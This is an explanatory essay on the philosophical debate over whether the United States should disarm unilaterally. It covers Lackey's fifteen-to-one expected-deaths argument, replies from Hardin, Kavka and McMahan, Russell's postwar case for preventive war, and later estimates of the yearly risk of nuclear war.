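# Expected-value arguments for and against unilateral nuclear disarmament

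## The choice between deterrence and disarming alone

Nuclear deterrence means preventing attack by keeping nuclear weapons and threatening to retaliate with them. The United States and the Soviet Union both practised it for most of the Cold War. In the early 1980s, a small group of philosophers asked whether the United States should stop, and whether giving up all its nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own would lower or raise the expected harm to humanity. Douglas Lackey and Jeff McMahan thought it would lower the expected harm, but Gregory Kavka and Russell Hardin doubted it. Since either course might end in catastrophe, the dispute depended on how likely and how bad each catastrophe was, and on how to choose when nobody can measure the chances.

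### Deterrence and the second strike

The idea of nuclear deterrence is almost as old as the bomb. In 1945 the economist Jacob Viner wrote that retaliation in equal terms was unavoidable, which made the atomic bomb "a war deterrent, a peace-making force". According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, this was the first use of the word "deterrent" in connection with the bomb.

For the threat to work, a country must be able to carry out a second strike, which means hitting back after the other side has struck first. Missile submarines are well suited to this because an attacker cannot count on finding them. Scott Sagan reports in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) that the political scientist Joseph Nye lists the submarines' invulnerability among the things that have not changed since the 1980s. The surviving force need not be large. Anthony Kenny, a British philosopher who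 opposed deterrence, granted in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that a single British Polaris submarine could do more damage than any Soviet government was likely to think tolerable.

A threat of nuclear retaliation has already failed by the time a country has to carry it out. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), Kavka describes a nation that sees this threat as its only reliable protection against a rival's nuclear attack or nuclear blackmail (the use of nuclear threats, or a few nuclear strikes, to force a country to give way). If the rival destroyed the nation in a surprise attack, firing back would kill many millions of innocent people and might even cause human extinction. The nation would then have conclusive moral reasons to hold its fire, but it cannot let the rival believe that it would. David Copp writes in the *Introduction* to a 1986 collection on deterrence and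 disarmament that a threat is useless unless the other side thinks it likely enough to be carried out. A government that relies on deterrence therefore has to build a system that makes retaliation actually likely, and accept the risk that the system will fire when it should not.

### Disarming alone and disarming by agreement

Unilateral nuclear disarmament means giving up all one's nuclear weapons while a nuclear-armed rival keeps its own. In negotiated disarmament, each side cuts its weapons on condition that the other does too. The British Labour Party moved from the first position to the second within a decade. In October 1981, the Christian Science Monitor's *Unilateralism gaining as possible British policy* reported that the party's leader, Michael Foot, had come out as an uncompromising unilateralist. In 1989, the party's national executive voted 17 to 8 to cut British weapons only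 in return for Soviet-bloc reductions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor Abandons Unilateral Policy*, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher expected "unilateralism in a different wrapping".

A country that negotiates keeps its weapons until it gets something in exchange, and it is no worse off if the talks fail. If it disarms alone, it gives up its second-strike capability with no promise in return, and its rival may then disarm too, carry on as before, or try to exploit the advantage.

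A country that gives up nuclear weapons can still defend itself by other means. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) combines unilateral disarmament with "nonnuclear defence", which could include much stronger conventional forces, a territorial militia and expanded civil defence. He claims only that this would be better than American deterrence at the time. His argument leaves open whether a third policy, such as keeping the smallest arsenal that would still deter a nuclear attack, would be better than either. Kenny proposed an intermediate policy of this kind, under which the West would scrap its land-based and airborne strategic weapons but keep at least part of its submarine force.

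### Why the question came up when it did

In 1979 the Soviet Union sent troops beyond its borders for the first time since 1968, and in 1980 Americans elected Ronald Reagan, who denounced the Soviets as a focus of evil. Reagan's secretary of state, Alexander Haig, spoke of firing nuclear "shots across the bow", and his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, of "prevailing" in a nuclear conflict. Lackey (1986), in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, thought that such remarks only reflected long-established American policy, but that the public had begun to take them seriously. In a September 1981 Gallup poll cited in the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!*, 70% of Americans considered nuclear war a real possibility. The next month 150,000 people demonstrated in London. On 12 June 1982 a larger crowd gathered in New York, which Lackey puts at 700,000 and the historian Lawrence Wittner,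 in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, at nearly a million.

Most of the American protesters wanted a freeze rather than unilateral disarmament. Under a freeze, both superpowers would agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner, Randall Forsberg, the researcher who launched the campaign, found peace groups already promoting an American moratorium and urged them to make it bilateral, because the great majority of Americans would then agree with them. Polls in 1983 found that 72% of Americans, on average, supported a freeze. Reagan still charged that it would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". That charge was a much stronger objection to the far more drastic policy that Lackey and McMahan defended.

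Philosophers took up nuclear deterrence when the wider public did. As Lackey put it, the demonstrators took to the streets and "the intellectuals sat down to their word ...". The work was slow at first because they had to master a second field. Lackey recalled spending weeks in 1981 finding facts about weapons systems that any local library could supply five years later. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops issued a pastoral letter that accepted deterrence on strict conditions, and in 1985 the journal *Ethics* devoted a special issue to the debate.

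In the summer of 1982, Lackey opened the exchange on disarming alone with "Missiles and Morals", in which he argued that a two-sided nuclear war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a nuclear attack on a disarmed United States. Hardin, a political theorist, replied in 1983 with "Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament". The same issue of *Philosophy and Public Affairs* included Kavka's "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament" and Lackey's answer to both, "Disarmament Revisited". Kavka had proposed a rule of choice that favoured deterrence in 1980. In a 1986 paper, McMahan set out a seven-step argument for disarming that gives great weight to future generations.

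Other critics condemned deterrence for the intentions it requires. Kenny held that if it is wrong to do something, it is wrong to intend it. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez started from the threat to destroy cities, and the New Oxford Review's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* describes their case. The dispute over the expected harm of disarming concerns only consequences. McMahan also opposed deterrence, but he rejected the argument from intentions in *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985).

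### Expected value

To compare two risky policies by their consequences one needs a common measure. The usual one is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. With probabilities *p* and values *v*,

expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

If only lives lost count, the sum is a number of expected deaths.

In a note to *Immoral Risks*, Lackey (1985) describes a sadistic dictator who holds 100 people and offers them two lotteries. In the first, someone draws one name from a hat and the person named dies. In the second, someone draws from slips numbered 0 to 99, and all 100 people die if the number is 54. The first lottery kills one person for certain. The second has a 1% chance of killing 100, so its expected number of deaths is also 1 (0.01 × 100). Each prisoner runs a 1% risk of death either way, and Lackey concludes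 that from the standpoint of prudence there is little reason to prefer either lottery.

Although the expected number of deaths in the second lottery is one, it has a 99 percent chance of killing nobody and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the group. McMahan thinks this difference matters a good deal when the group is all of humanity, because a risk of collective death is also a risk to everyone who might have lived later.

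Counting expected deaths does not by itself favour disarmament. In a 1986 review of Kenny's book, Lackey imagines a nation that can cut the chance of a nuclear attack on itself from 90% to 10% by building a "Retaliation Machine" that is sure to strike back. The nation has no other way to get this reduction and will never strike first. Lackey also stipulates that not many more people would die if the machine fired than in an attack on the nation without it. If 10 million people die in either case, expected deaths are 9 million without the machine and 1 million with it, so a person who cares only about consequences would build it. Lackey opposed actual deterrence because he thought the United States was not in this position. He argued that the war deterrence might lead to would be far deadlier than an attack on a disarmed country, and he did not believe that deterrence reduced the chance of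 nuclear war enough to make up for that.

### Two policies and four outcomes

For the superpowers, the calculation needs at least four outcomes. The first is a two-sided nuclear war, in which both powers use nuclear weapons on a large scale. The second is a one-sided nuclear attack on a country that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. The third is Soviet domination, in which the Soviet Union controls the United States and its allies, directly or through threats. The fourth is continued peace, without any of these. The table lists the harm of each outcome, with continued peace set at zero, and its probability under each policy.

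| Outcome | Harm | Chance if the United States keeps deterrence | Chance if it disarms alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided nuclear war | *W* | *w* | close to zero, unless it rearms |
| One-sided nuclear attack | *A* | close to zero, since it can reply | *a* |
| Soviet domination | *S* | *s* | *s* + *d* |
| Continued peace | 0 | the remainder | the remainder |

Here *d* is the amount by which disarming raises the chance of domination. The risk *s* is present under both policies and cancels out, so disarming has the lower expected harm when

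*w* × *W* > (*a* × *A*) + (*d* × *S*)

The left side is the danger that disarming removes, and the right side is the two dangers that it creates or makes worse. As an invented example, suppose a two-sided war counts as 100 units of harm, a one-sided attack as 10 and domination as 20. Suppose also that *w* and *a* are both 5% and *d* is 10 percentage points. The left side is then 5 units and the right side is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, so disarming is better. Someone who thinks worse of Soviet rule might put the harm of domination at 50, still only half that of a two-sided war. The right side then becomes 5.5, and deterrence is better, although no probability has changed.

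The comparison therefore requires estimates of three harms and three probabilities, all over the same period. McMahan suggests the next 30 years. It also requires a rule for classifying borderline cases. McMahan counts one or two nuclear strikes meant to force a surrender as a possible harm of domination, not as nuclear war. The table omits conventional war in Europe, which disarming might make more likely.

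The parties agree on very little of this. McMahan and Kavka both rank nuclear war as a worse disaster than domination, but the ranking does not show how much worse, and lives lost are a poor measure of lost political freedom. McMahan calls the chance of nuclear war under deterrence "significant". Kenny twice mentions the objection that this chance is really quite small, while a Soviet nuclear attack on a disarmed West is nearly certain. McMahan sees no reason why the Soviets would launch a large attack. As for *d*, he concedes that disarming would raise the chance of domination and calls the size of the increase "a matter of speculation".

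Better research might narrow these gaps, but experience with other rare disasters is discouraging. Copp points to two examples from 1986. Two months before the accident at Chernobyl, a Soviet magazine quoted the Ukrainian power minister as putting the chance of a reactor meltdown at one in 10,000 years. Estimates of the risk of a fatal accident to the American space shuttle had ranged from one in 100 flights to one in 100,000 before a shuttle was lost that year. If *w* were uncertain by a factor of a thousand, careful estimates of the other five numbers would hardly matter. Kenny, as Lackey reads him, responded that nobody knows the probabilities. Lackey thought it better to argue at length that the estimates made by defenders of deterrence were false, and he made the task easier by first comparing the policies in lives alone. If domination itself kills nobody, its row drops out, leaving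 *w* × *W* to be compared with *a* × *A*.

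## Lackey's count of expected deaths and the replies to it

With Soviet domination left out of the count, the choice between deterrence and disarming alone depends on the expected deaths from a two-sided nuclear war and from a one-sided nuclear attack. In "Missiles and Morals", Lackey argued that a one-sided attack would be so much the smaller disaster that a country could accept a far higher chance of it. Lackey restated the argument three years later in *Immoral Risks*. It has five steps:

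1. The main test of a nuclear weapons policy is the number of lives it costs or saves.
2. If the United States keeps deterrence, the nuclear war to reckon with is two-sided. If it disarms alone, the war to reckon with is a one-sided attack.
3. The two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people as the one-sided attack.
4. Deterrence therefore saves lives only if it makes nuclear war more than fifteen times less likely than it would be after disarming.
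5. Deterrence does not make nuclear war that much less likely.

He concluded that a utilitarian, who judges a policy by the total good and harm it does, should condemn deterrence in its existing form.

Lackey can grant that nuclear weapons deter attacks. By his count, disarming would still lead to fewer expected deaths even if a Soviet nuclear attack on a United States without nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as war is now.

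### The break-even point

Suppose a one-sided attack would kill 10 million people, a two-sided war would kill 150 million, and the chance of a two-sided war under deterrence is 1% over some period. The expected deaths under deterrence are then 1.5 million (0.01 × 150 million). The table compares this figure with the expected deaths under disarmament at three different chances of a one-sided attack.

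| Chance of a one-sided attack after disarming | Expected deaths with deterrence | Expected deaths after disarming | Fewer expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 1 million | Disarming |
| 15% | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | Neither |
| 20% | 1.5 million | 2 million | Deterrence |

The break-even point is 15%, and it depends only on the ratio between the two death tolls. It would be the same if the attack killed 1 million people and the war 15 million.

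The break-even point rises with the chance of a two-sided war. It is 1.5% if that chance is 0.1%, and 75% if that chance is 5%. If the chance is above one in fifteen, or about 6.7%, there is no break-even point, and disarming has fewer expected deaths even if a Soviet attack is certain to follow.

Kenny mentions the objection that war is unlikely with deterrence and an attack is nearly certain without it, which succeeds if both claims are true. If the chance of war is 1% with deterrence and the chance of attack is 95% without it, the expected deaths are 1.5 million with deterrence and 9.5 million after disarming. Lackey complained in his review that Kenny never answered this objection, because Kenny concentrated on how bad nuclear war would be and neglected its probability. The fifteen-to-one ratio also concerns how bad the wars would be, so it can't settle the question without the fifth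 step.

Showing that deterrence will eventually fail is also not enough to make the case for disarmament. In a note to *Immoral Risks*, Lackey asks whether anyone can honestly believe that superpower deterrence could last more than 10,000 years without a catastrophe. If the risk under deterrence is as low as one in 10,000 each year, the break-even risk under disarmament is 15 in 10,000, or about one in 667, each year. Anyone who thinks a disarmed United States would run a greater risk than that should still prefer deterrence, if lives are all that count.

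### The size of the two wars

*Immoral Risks* supports the ratio itself only with the phrase "a variety of reasons". Some are easy to supply. A two-sided war kills people in both countries, and McMahan thinks such a war would be unlikely to stay limited. He also points out that the Soviet Union had aimed a large share of its weapons at American missile silos and bomber bases. If the United States scrapped its missiles and bombers, most of the Soviet missiles would lose their targets.

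These differences make a two-sided war much deadlier than a one-sided attack, but a ratio of fifteen is high. Lackey gives the populations as 234 million for the United States and 272 million for the Soviet Union, a total of 506 million. Even if a two-sided war killed all of them, a one-sided attack could kill at most about 34 million Americans, or one in seven, for the ratio to be at least fifteen. If the war killed half of them, the limit would be about 17 million, or one American in fourteen. Deaths in Europe and elsewhere would raise these limits, as would a nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Scientists described nuclear winter in detail only after Lackey had published his estimate.

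So the ratio holds only if the Soviet attack on a disarmed United States would be fairly small. It is reasonable to think the most likely attack would be. McMahan argues that a disarmed United States would pose no offensive threat, so the Soviets would have no defensive reason to strike it, and that it is too cynical to expect an attack from sheer malice. He thinks they might make a few selective strikes to force a surrender.

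Lackey compared the most likely kinds of war, but expected deaths depend on the average toll. Suppose nine attacks in ten would kill 10 million people and the tenth would kill 100 million. The average is then 19 million, and if a two-sided war would still kill 150 million, the ratio falls from fifteen to about eight and the break-even point from 15% to about 8%. The toll of two-sided wars would vary too. Some might stop early, and a few might be much worse than the typical one, so it is hard to say which way a full average would move the ratio.

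Lackey's comparison also leaves out other ways of keeping nuclear weapons. He was arguing against deterrence as the United States then practised it. The philosopher James Sterba says Lackey's case rests partly on comparing disarmament with "victory or detente strategies", so Lackey did not treat all nuclear strategies as the same. But he was suspicious even of a small force. In a review of Kenny, who wanted to keep a few submarines, Lackey objected that each American missile submarine carried about 200 warheads. He added that submarines were the hardest weapons to command and control, and so perhaps posed the greatest danger of an accidental or unauthorised attack.

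In the same review, however, he granted that bombers, land-based missiles and submarines together carry a greater risk than submarines alone. Suppose a submarine-only force would halve the chance of a two-sided war to 0.5%, with the same death toll, and would still deter a one-sided attack. Its expected deaths would be 0.75 million, compared with 1.5 million for the full arsenal and 1 million for disarming if the chance of attack is 10%. On these figures, Lackey is right that disarming is better than the existing policy, but keeping only submarines is better than either.

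### The exchange of 1983

Hardin's reply in *Philosophy and Public Affairs* ran to nineteen pages and Kavka's to six, and Lackey answered both in five.

Hardin (1986) did not object to judging nuclear policy by its results. In *Deterrence and Moral Theory*, he wrote that nuclear weapons "elevate concern with outcomes over concern with actions", because they may bring about the most grievous outcome imaginable. He and Lackey could therefore accept the same method and still disagree about what disarming would do.

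Mutual disarmament, the alternative named in the title of Hardin's 1983 paper "Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament", changes the arithmetic. A country that keeps its weapons may be able to give them up in exchange for disarmament by the other side. If it has a 40% chance of an early agreement that ends the danger, its chance of a two-sided war falls from 1% to 0.6%, and the break-even point for disarming alone falls from 15% to 9%. A supporter of disarming alone can answer that the other side might follow without an agreement. McMahan thought the Soviets might cut their arsenal because tensions had eased, or because they did not want to look relentlessly militaristic beside a disarmed America.

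McMahan also replied to two objections that Hardin had suggested to him, both of which bear on Lackey's count. The first is that the Soviets might attack a disarmed United States to stop it from rearming. McMahan answered that to do so they would have to destroy all of the country's many nuclear reactors, and that the vast global fallout resulting from this would surely deter them.

If this reply is right, the attack is less likely but would also be much deadlier. An attack that spread fallout around the world would not be the small, one-sided attack that the fifteen-to-one ratio assumes. Elsewhere in his argument, McMahan relies on the prospect of American rearmament to help discourage Soviet blackmail and conventional war. But the more seriously the Soviets took that prospect, the more reason they would have to strike before the United States rearmed.

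Hardin also objected that American disarmament would remove the main obstacle to a Soviet pre-emptive strike on China. McMahan replied that American retaliation for such a strike was already extremely unlikely, and that the Soviets would worry more about the damage to their international reputation. If he is right about retaliation, American weapons did little to protect China, and disarming would put few Chinese lives at risk. China also had its own nuclear weapons.

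Even a small extra risk of a strike on China could matter, though, because a billion people live there, and Lackey's two kinds of war do not include such a strike. Suppose that it would kill 50 million people and that American disarmament would make it one percentage point more likely. Expected deaths from disarming then rise by 0.5 million, and the break-even chance of an attack on the United States drops from 15% to 10%.

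Others objected that lives are too narrow a measure. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey acknowledged that many people worried about other effects, such as a greater chance of nuclear blackmail. He had considered these in "Missiles and Morals" and in his 1984 book *Moral Principles and Nuclear Weapons*, but regarded deaths as the primary effect. In his review of Kenny, he called the danger of blackmail real but "very much exaggerated". Kavka gave domination more weight. In his 1980 paper, he treated it as a disaster alongside nuclear war and, on McMahan's reading, assumed that domination after disarming was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence.

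With a 1% chance of a two-sided war and a 10% chance of a one-sided attack, disarming saves 0.5 million expected deaths. If disarming also raises the chance of Soviet domination by ten percentage points, Lackey's result is reversed when domination is counted as worse than 5 million deaths, which is only a thirtieth of the toll of the two-sided war in the example. Many people who agree that nuclear war is far worse than Soviet rule would still put the harm of Soviet rule above that figure. For them, Lackey's argument works only if disarming raises the chance of domination by much less than ten points.

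Lackey thought that the rise might be small, because conquering the country might not be worthwhile. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, discussed a 1915 essay by the British philosopher Bertrand Russell. Russell imagined that England disbanded its army and navy after a generation of training in passive resistance. Germany would have no pretext for war, and if it invaded anyway, it could occupy England but could hardly exploit it. By 1940 Russell had decided that these methods would not work against the Nazis. Lackey replied that a country without nuclear weapons could still have an army and a navy, and that the losses involved in conquering it might deter any rational power. He answered the objection that this assumes a rational opponent by saying that nuclear deterrence assumes one too.

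### Russell's case for threatening war

Thirty years after that essay, Russell used the comparison between a small one-sided war and a large two-sided one to argue for threatening the Soviet Union with war. In the British magazine *Cavalcade* in October 1945, he proposed a new confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would have to join. If it still refused after being given time to consider, he wrote, "A casus belli would not be difficult to find."

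Russell repeated the call, with more or fewer qualifications, for the next three years. Lackey finds a utilitarian argument behind it. Once the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a two-sided atomic war was likely eventually. A one-sided war fought before the Soviet Union had them would be far smaller. If these were the only alternatives, the one-sided war was the lesser evil, even for someone who gave somewhat less weight to future harms.

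In January 1948 Russell added that the Soviet government would very probably give way if the rest of the world threatened war over the control of atomic energy. If it did not, he thought the war might be short, because only one side would have the bomb. In 1959 the interviewer John Freeman asked him whether he would have been prepared to carry out the threat, and Russell said he would.

Russell and Lackey rank the two wars the same way, and Lackey's ratio would make Russell's case look strong. Suppose that a one-sided war would prevent a later two-sided war with fifteen times as many deaths. Starting the one-sided war then leads to fewer expected deaths whenever the chance of the later war is above 6.7%. Russell proposed only an ultimatum, and if there is a one-in-four chance that the Soviets refuse and the war goes ahead, a 1.7% chance of the later war is enough to justify it. A count of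 expected deaths doesn't distinguish between killing Russians on purpose and leaving Americans open to an attack that someone else might make.

Lackey's main reply was that Russell was wrong to assume that the bomb gave the United States a decisive advantage. The American stockpile held only two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. An American report of 1949 argued that even 100 accurately placed bombs could not cripple the Red Army's ability to move west. Delivering the bombs was also a problem. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of the American strategic bomber force failed to get off the ground. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, the next year, no bomber completed its mission as planned.

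Lackey concluded that a preventive war in 1948 could only have led to a massacre of innocent people in Russia and a Soviet occupation of continental Western Europe. He suspected that the ultimatum alone might have caused the occupation. If so, Russell had greatly underestimated the harm of the one-sided war. He had also overestimated what it would achieve, since a Soviet Union in control of Western Europe could then have built its own bomb.

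Russell could not have known the size of the stockpile, which Lackey calls perhaps the best-kept secret of the post-war era. Lackey thought Russell should have allowed for his ignorance. When an audience member asked in November 1948 why he expected a quick victory, Russell answered that "some people who knew" had told him so.

Lackey also complained that Russell had left out alternatives. He said the *Cavalcade* article posed a false dilemma between nuclear war and worldwide domination by the Kremlin. Events bear Lackey out, since neither a two-sided nuclear war nor Soviet rule over the West occurred between the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949 and the dissolution of the Soviet Union in 1991.

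According to Hardin, President Eisenhower reputedly considered a pre-emptive attack similar to the one Russell proposed, shortly before the Soviets could reach the United States with nuclear weapons, but had rejected the idea by the autumn of 1954. Hardin found Russell's version rather more humane because it gave the Soviets an ultimatum first. Lackey gave Russell less credit for this, because the ultimatum in *Cavalcade* required the Soviet Union to give up its national sovereignty. On such terms, Lackey saw almost no difference between a conditional and an unconditional call for war.

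### Lackey's own facts

Lackey wrote in the same essay that it is a disaster for a utilitarian analysis "if one does not get one's facts straight". His own argument could go wrong in the same way, and two of its most important facts were harder to check than Russell's. The number of American bombs in 1948 was secret, but some people knew it, and a historian published the figures in 1982. Nobody could have looked up how likely the Soviets were to attack a disarmed United States, or how many people they would kill, because both depended on what Soviet leaders would do in a situation that had never arisen.

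The nearest precedent is the United States' own conduct when it was the stronger nuclear power, and Lackey's account of it does not entirely support his case. In a note to *Immoral Risks*, he says that the United States contemplated preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1948 and 1954, and against China in 1964, and that it held back each time for mainly military rather than moral reasons. He meant to deny the United States moral credit for its restraint. But if the stronger power held back mainly because it expected the war to go badly, a disarmed United States could not count on moral restraint from the Soviet Union. It would have to use conventional forces to make an attack look unprofitable, which Lackey believed it could do. In the 1980s the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and reliable missiles to deliver them, so it would have had far fewer military reasons to hesitate than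 the United States had in 1948.

The precedent also counts against the view that an attack on a disarmed country is nearly certain. For four years only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them on its main rival. But this is a single case, and the American force was small and unreliable. It cannot show whether the chance of a Soviet attack would have been nearer 5% or 20%.

Disarming is at least easier to reverse than the war Russell was prepared to start. A country that found it had misjudged its rival could begin to rebuild its arsenal, although until it finished it would be exposed to the pre-emptive strike described in Hardin's first objection.

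Lackey's ratio also leaves some room for error, but how much depends on the two probabilities. If the chance of a two-sided war is 1% and the chance of a one-sided attack is 5%, disarming has no more expected deaths than deterrence as long as the true ratio is at least five. If the chance of a one-sided attack is 12% and the chance of a two-sided war is still 1%, the ratio has to be at least twelve. Deterrence would then have fewer expected deaths if an average one-sided attack killed 13 million people instead of 10 million.

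## How likely nuclear war is with deterrence and without it

In his fifth step, Lackey compares the chance of a two-sided war under deterrence with the chance of a one-sided attack after disarming. McMahan gives no number for either, but he offers five reasons why deterrence carries a significant chance of war and six why disarming would lower it.

His argument would still hold if war were unlikely under deterrence, as long as it were even less likely without it. But McMahan points out that a small risk can't be reduced by much. If the chance of war over 30 years is only 2%, disarming can lower it by at most two percentage points, and could easily raise the chance of Soviet domination by more than that.

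### McMahan's reasons

McMahan argues that weapons that can destroy the other side's weapons are also suited to a first strike. As both superpowers deployed more of them, each had more reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate, and so more reason to fire first. He thinks American disarmament would cut the chance of a pre-emptive strike "virtually to zero", because the United States could no longer launch one and the Soviet Union would have lost its main target.

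The superpowers also competed in research, since neither could risk the other making a decisive discovery alone. Early work on missile defence led to missiles with several separately aimed warheads, which made a first strike look more feasible. If the United States disarmed, one of the two main competitors would stop competing.

War could also start by accident or mistake. McMahan thinks this would most likely happen because one side wrongly believed it was under attack and launched its missiles, and he notes that false alarms were disturbingly frequent. A disarmed United States could not fire by mistake, and an accidental Soviet launch could not lead to American retaliation and further escalation.

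McMahan's fourth danger is the spread of nuclear weapons. Any country can use the usual arguments for having a deterrent, and one country's arsenal frightens others. Fear of the superpowers prompted China to build the bomb, fear of China partly explains India's programme, and fear of India spurred Pakistan's. He expects that a disarmed United States would export less nuclear material, meet its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and set an example.

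Deterrence also increases hostility. Politicians exaggerate the enemy threat to win support for weapons programmes, and McMahan suggests that people may need to hate those they threaten to annihilate to live with making the threat. He regards this mutual fear as the most important cause of the danger. He thinks disarming would ease that fear by reassuring the Soviets about American intentions. His sixth reason is that the Soviets might then cut their own arsenal.

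The effects of American disarmament on pre-emptive strikes and accidents do not depend on Soviet goodwill. If the United States has no missiles, none can go off by mistake, and the Soviet Union has no reason to strike first to destroy them. The effect on research depends partly on Soviet choices, because the Soviet Union could go on developing new weapons without a rival. Reassurance and Soviet cuts depend almost entirely on Soviet goodwill, or at least on whether the Soviets care about their reputation.

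McMahan's case is weaker than he suggests on proliferation, which depends mainly on other countries. He argues elsewhere in the paper that the Soviets would have a reason not to blackmail a disarmed United States, because doing so might frighten other countries into building nuclear weapons. But countries that had relied on American protection might build them before any blackmail began.

The effects of disarmament that do not depend on an adversary's goodwill reduce only the chance of a two-sided war. They do not prevent a deliberate attack on a country that cannot retaliate. To argue that such an attack is unlikely, McMahan relies on his view that the Soviets would have little reason to launch one.

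### How a yearly chance adds up

McMahan asks about the next 30 years, while most later estimates are for a single year. If the chance of war is *p* each year, and each year is independent of the others, then

chance of war within *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the annual risk of nuclear war is 1%, the chance of war within 30 years is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the annual risk is 0.1%, the chance is about 3%. Matthew Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that even this lower risk becomes large if deterrence has to last long enough. Over 1,000 years, it comes to 63%.

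The difference between these yearly figures is large enough to decide Lackey's comparison. By his count, disarming is better once the chance of a two-sided war passes 6.7%, even if an attack on the disarmed country is certain. A yearly chance of about 0.23% adds up to 6.7% over 30 years. Over that period, Lackey therefore needs an argument about Soviet intentions if the yearly chance is 0.1%, but hardly needs one if it is 1%.

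In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey used a different comparison, between deterrence and driving. He supposed that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States and that American drivers kill 20,000 people a year. Drivers would take 10,000 years to kill as many, so deterrence is less risky than driving only if it leads to catastrophe less than once in 10,000 years, a chance of 0.01% a year.

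This standard is very demanding, and it depends on the assumed death toll. If the war killed 20 million people outside the United States, a rate of once in 1,000 years would meet it. The comparison also leaves out the risk of disarming, which might also be greater than the risk of driving.

### Estimates of the yearly chance

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so nobody can calculate the risk from past frequencies. In October 2026 a commission set up by *The Lancet*, a medical journal, named nuclear war as one of two threats that might cause human extinction this century. Anderson reports in *Is The World Ending?* (2026) that the commission had no historical record to model and took its odds from a 2022 forecasting tournament.

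In 2026, the physicist David Gross put the risk of nuclear war at about 2% a year, an estimate he called crude, in an interview summarised in Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*. At that rate, war becomes more likely than not after about 35 years.

Engineers use a more systematic method, the fault tree, to study accidents that have not happened yet. A fault tree works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applies this method to a war in which the United States or Russia fires because it mistakes a false alarm for an attack.

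In the American warning system, operators confer at the first sign of attack. They did so between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the warning, they hold a more serious conference. They held two in each of three years during that period and none in the other four. If they are still confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who decides whether to fire.

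The records give rates for the early steps but not for the last ones, because no president has launched missiles in response to a false alarm. The model estimates the missing rates from the number of times that something could have gone wrong and did not, starting from the assumption that every failure rate is equally likely. After ten opportunities without a failure, the average chance that the next will fail is one in twelve. That may well be too high, and Barrett and his co-authors accept that some of their inputs probably are, but their model also leaves out many ways in which a war could start.

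In 10,000 runs of the model, with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, the median chance of accidental war was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%. The middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350. The median fell to 0.3% under the assumption that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis.

Barrett and colleagues also found that if only one country lowered its alert level half the time, the risk would fall by about a quarter. By the same reasoning, if one country could never fire, the risk would fall by about half. This supports McMahan's claim about accidents, and the reduction would require nothing from the other side. The remaining risk comes from Russian launches, and Russian officers would have less reason to believe the United States was attacking if it had no missiles.

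RAND, an American research organisation, has drawn fault trees for the same kind of war. It noted that the United States did not seem to use any method consistently to assess the risk.

Other researchers study near misses. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) collected 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war. They describe the collection as a first step towards quantifying the probability of nuclear war.

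It is hard to judge how close a near miss came to war, and even the Americans who managed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 disagreed widely. Hellman reports in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled no real risk. If such a crisis happens once every 66 years, the yearly chance of war from these crises is about 0.015% using Bundy's figure and 0.5% using the lower of Kennedy's.

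Hellman puts the yearly chance of a major nuclear war at roughly 1%. He thinks 10% is too high, since deterrence had by then lasted 66 years without a war. He thinks 0.1% is too low because deterrence would then have to survive for about 1,000 years and some fifteen crises like the Cuban one, at least one of which would probably end in war. That outcome is almost certain on Kennedy's odds but has only a 14% chance on Bundy's, so Hellman's argument against 0.1% holds only if Bundy was much too optimistic.

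There is good reason to think he was. The Americans did not know that the Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. According to one crew member, a captain ordered his crew to arm one after American destroyers dropped practice depth charges, but another officer talked him out of it. Kennedy's advisers, many of whom favoured invading Cuba, also did not know that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion.

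*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough survey, of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The typical participant spent nine hours on it. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%.

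Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were settled within six months, so their record may be a poor guide to events 20 years away. The experts' record is no better established. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that is consistent with a 20% forecast, so it is little evidence of who is right.

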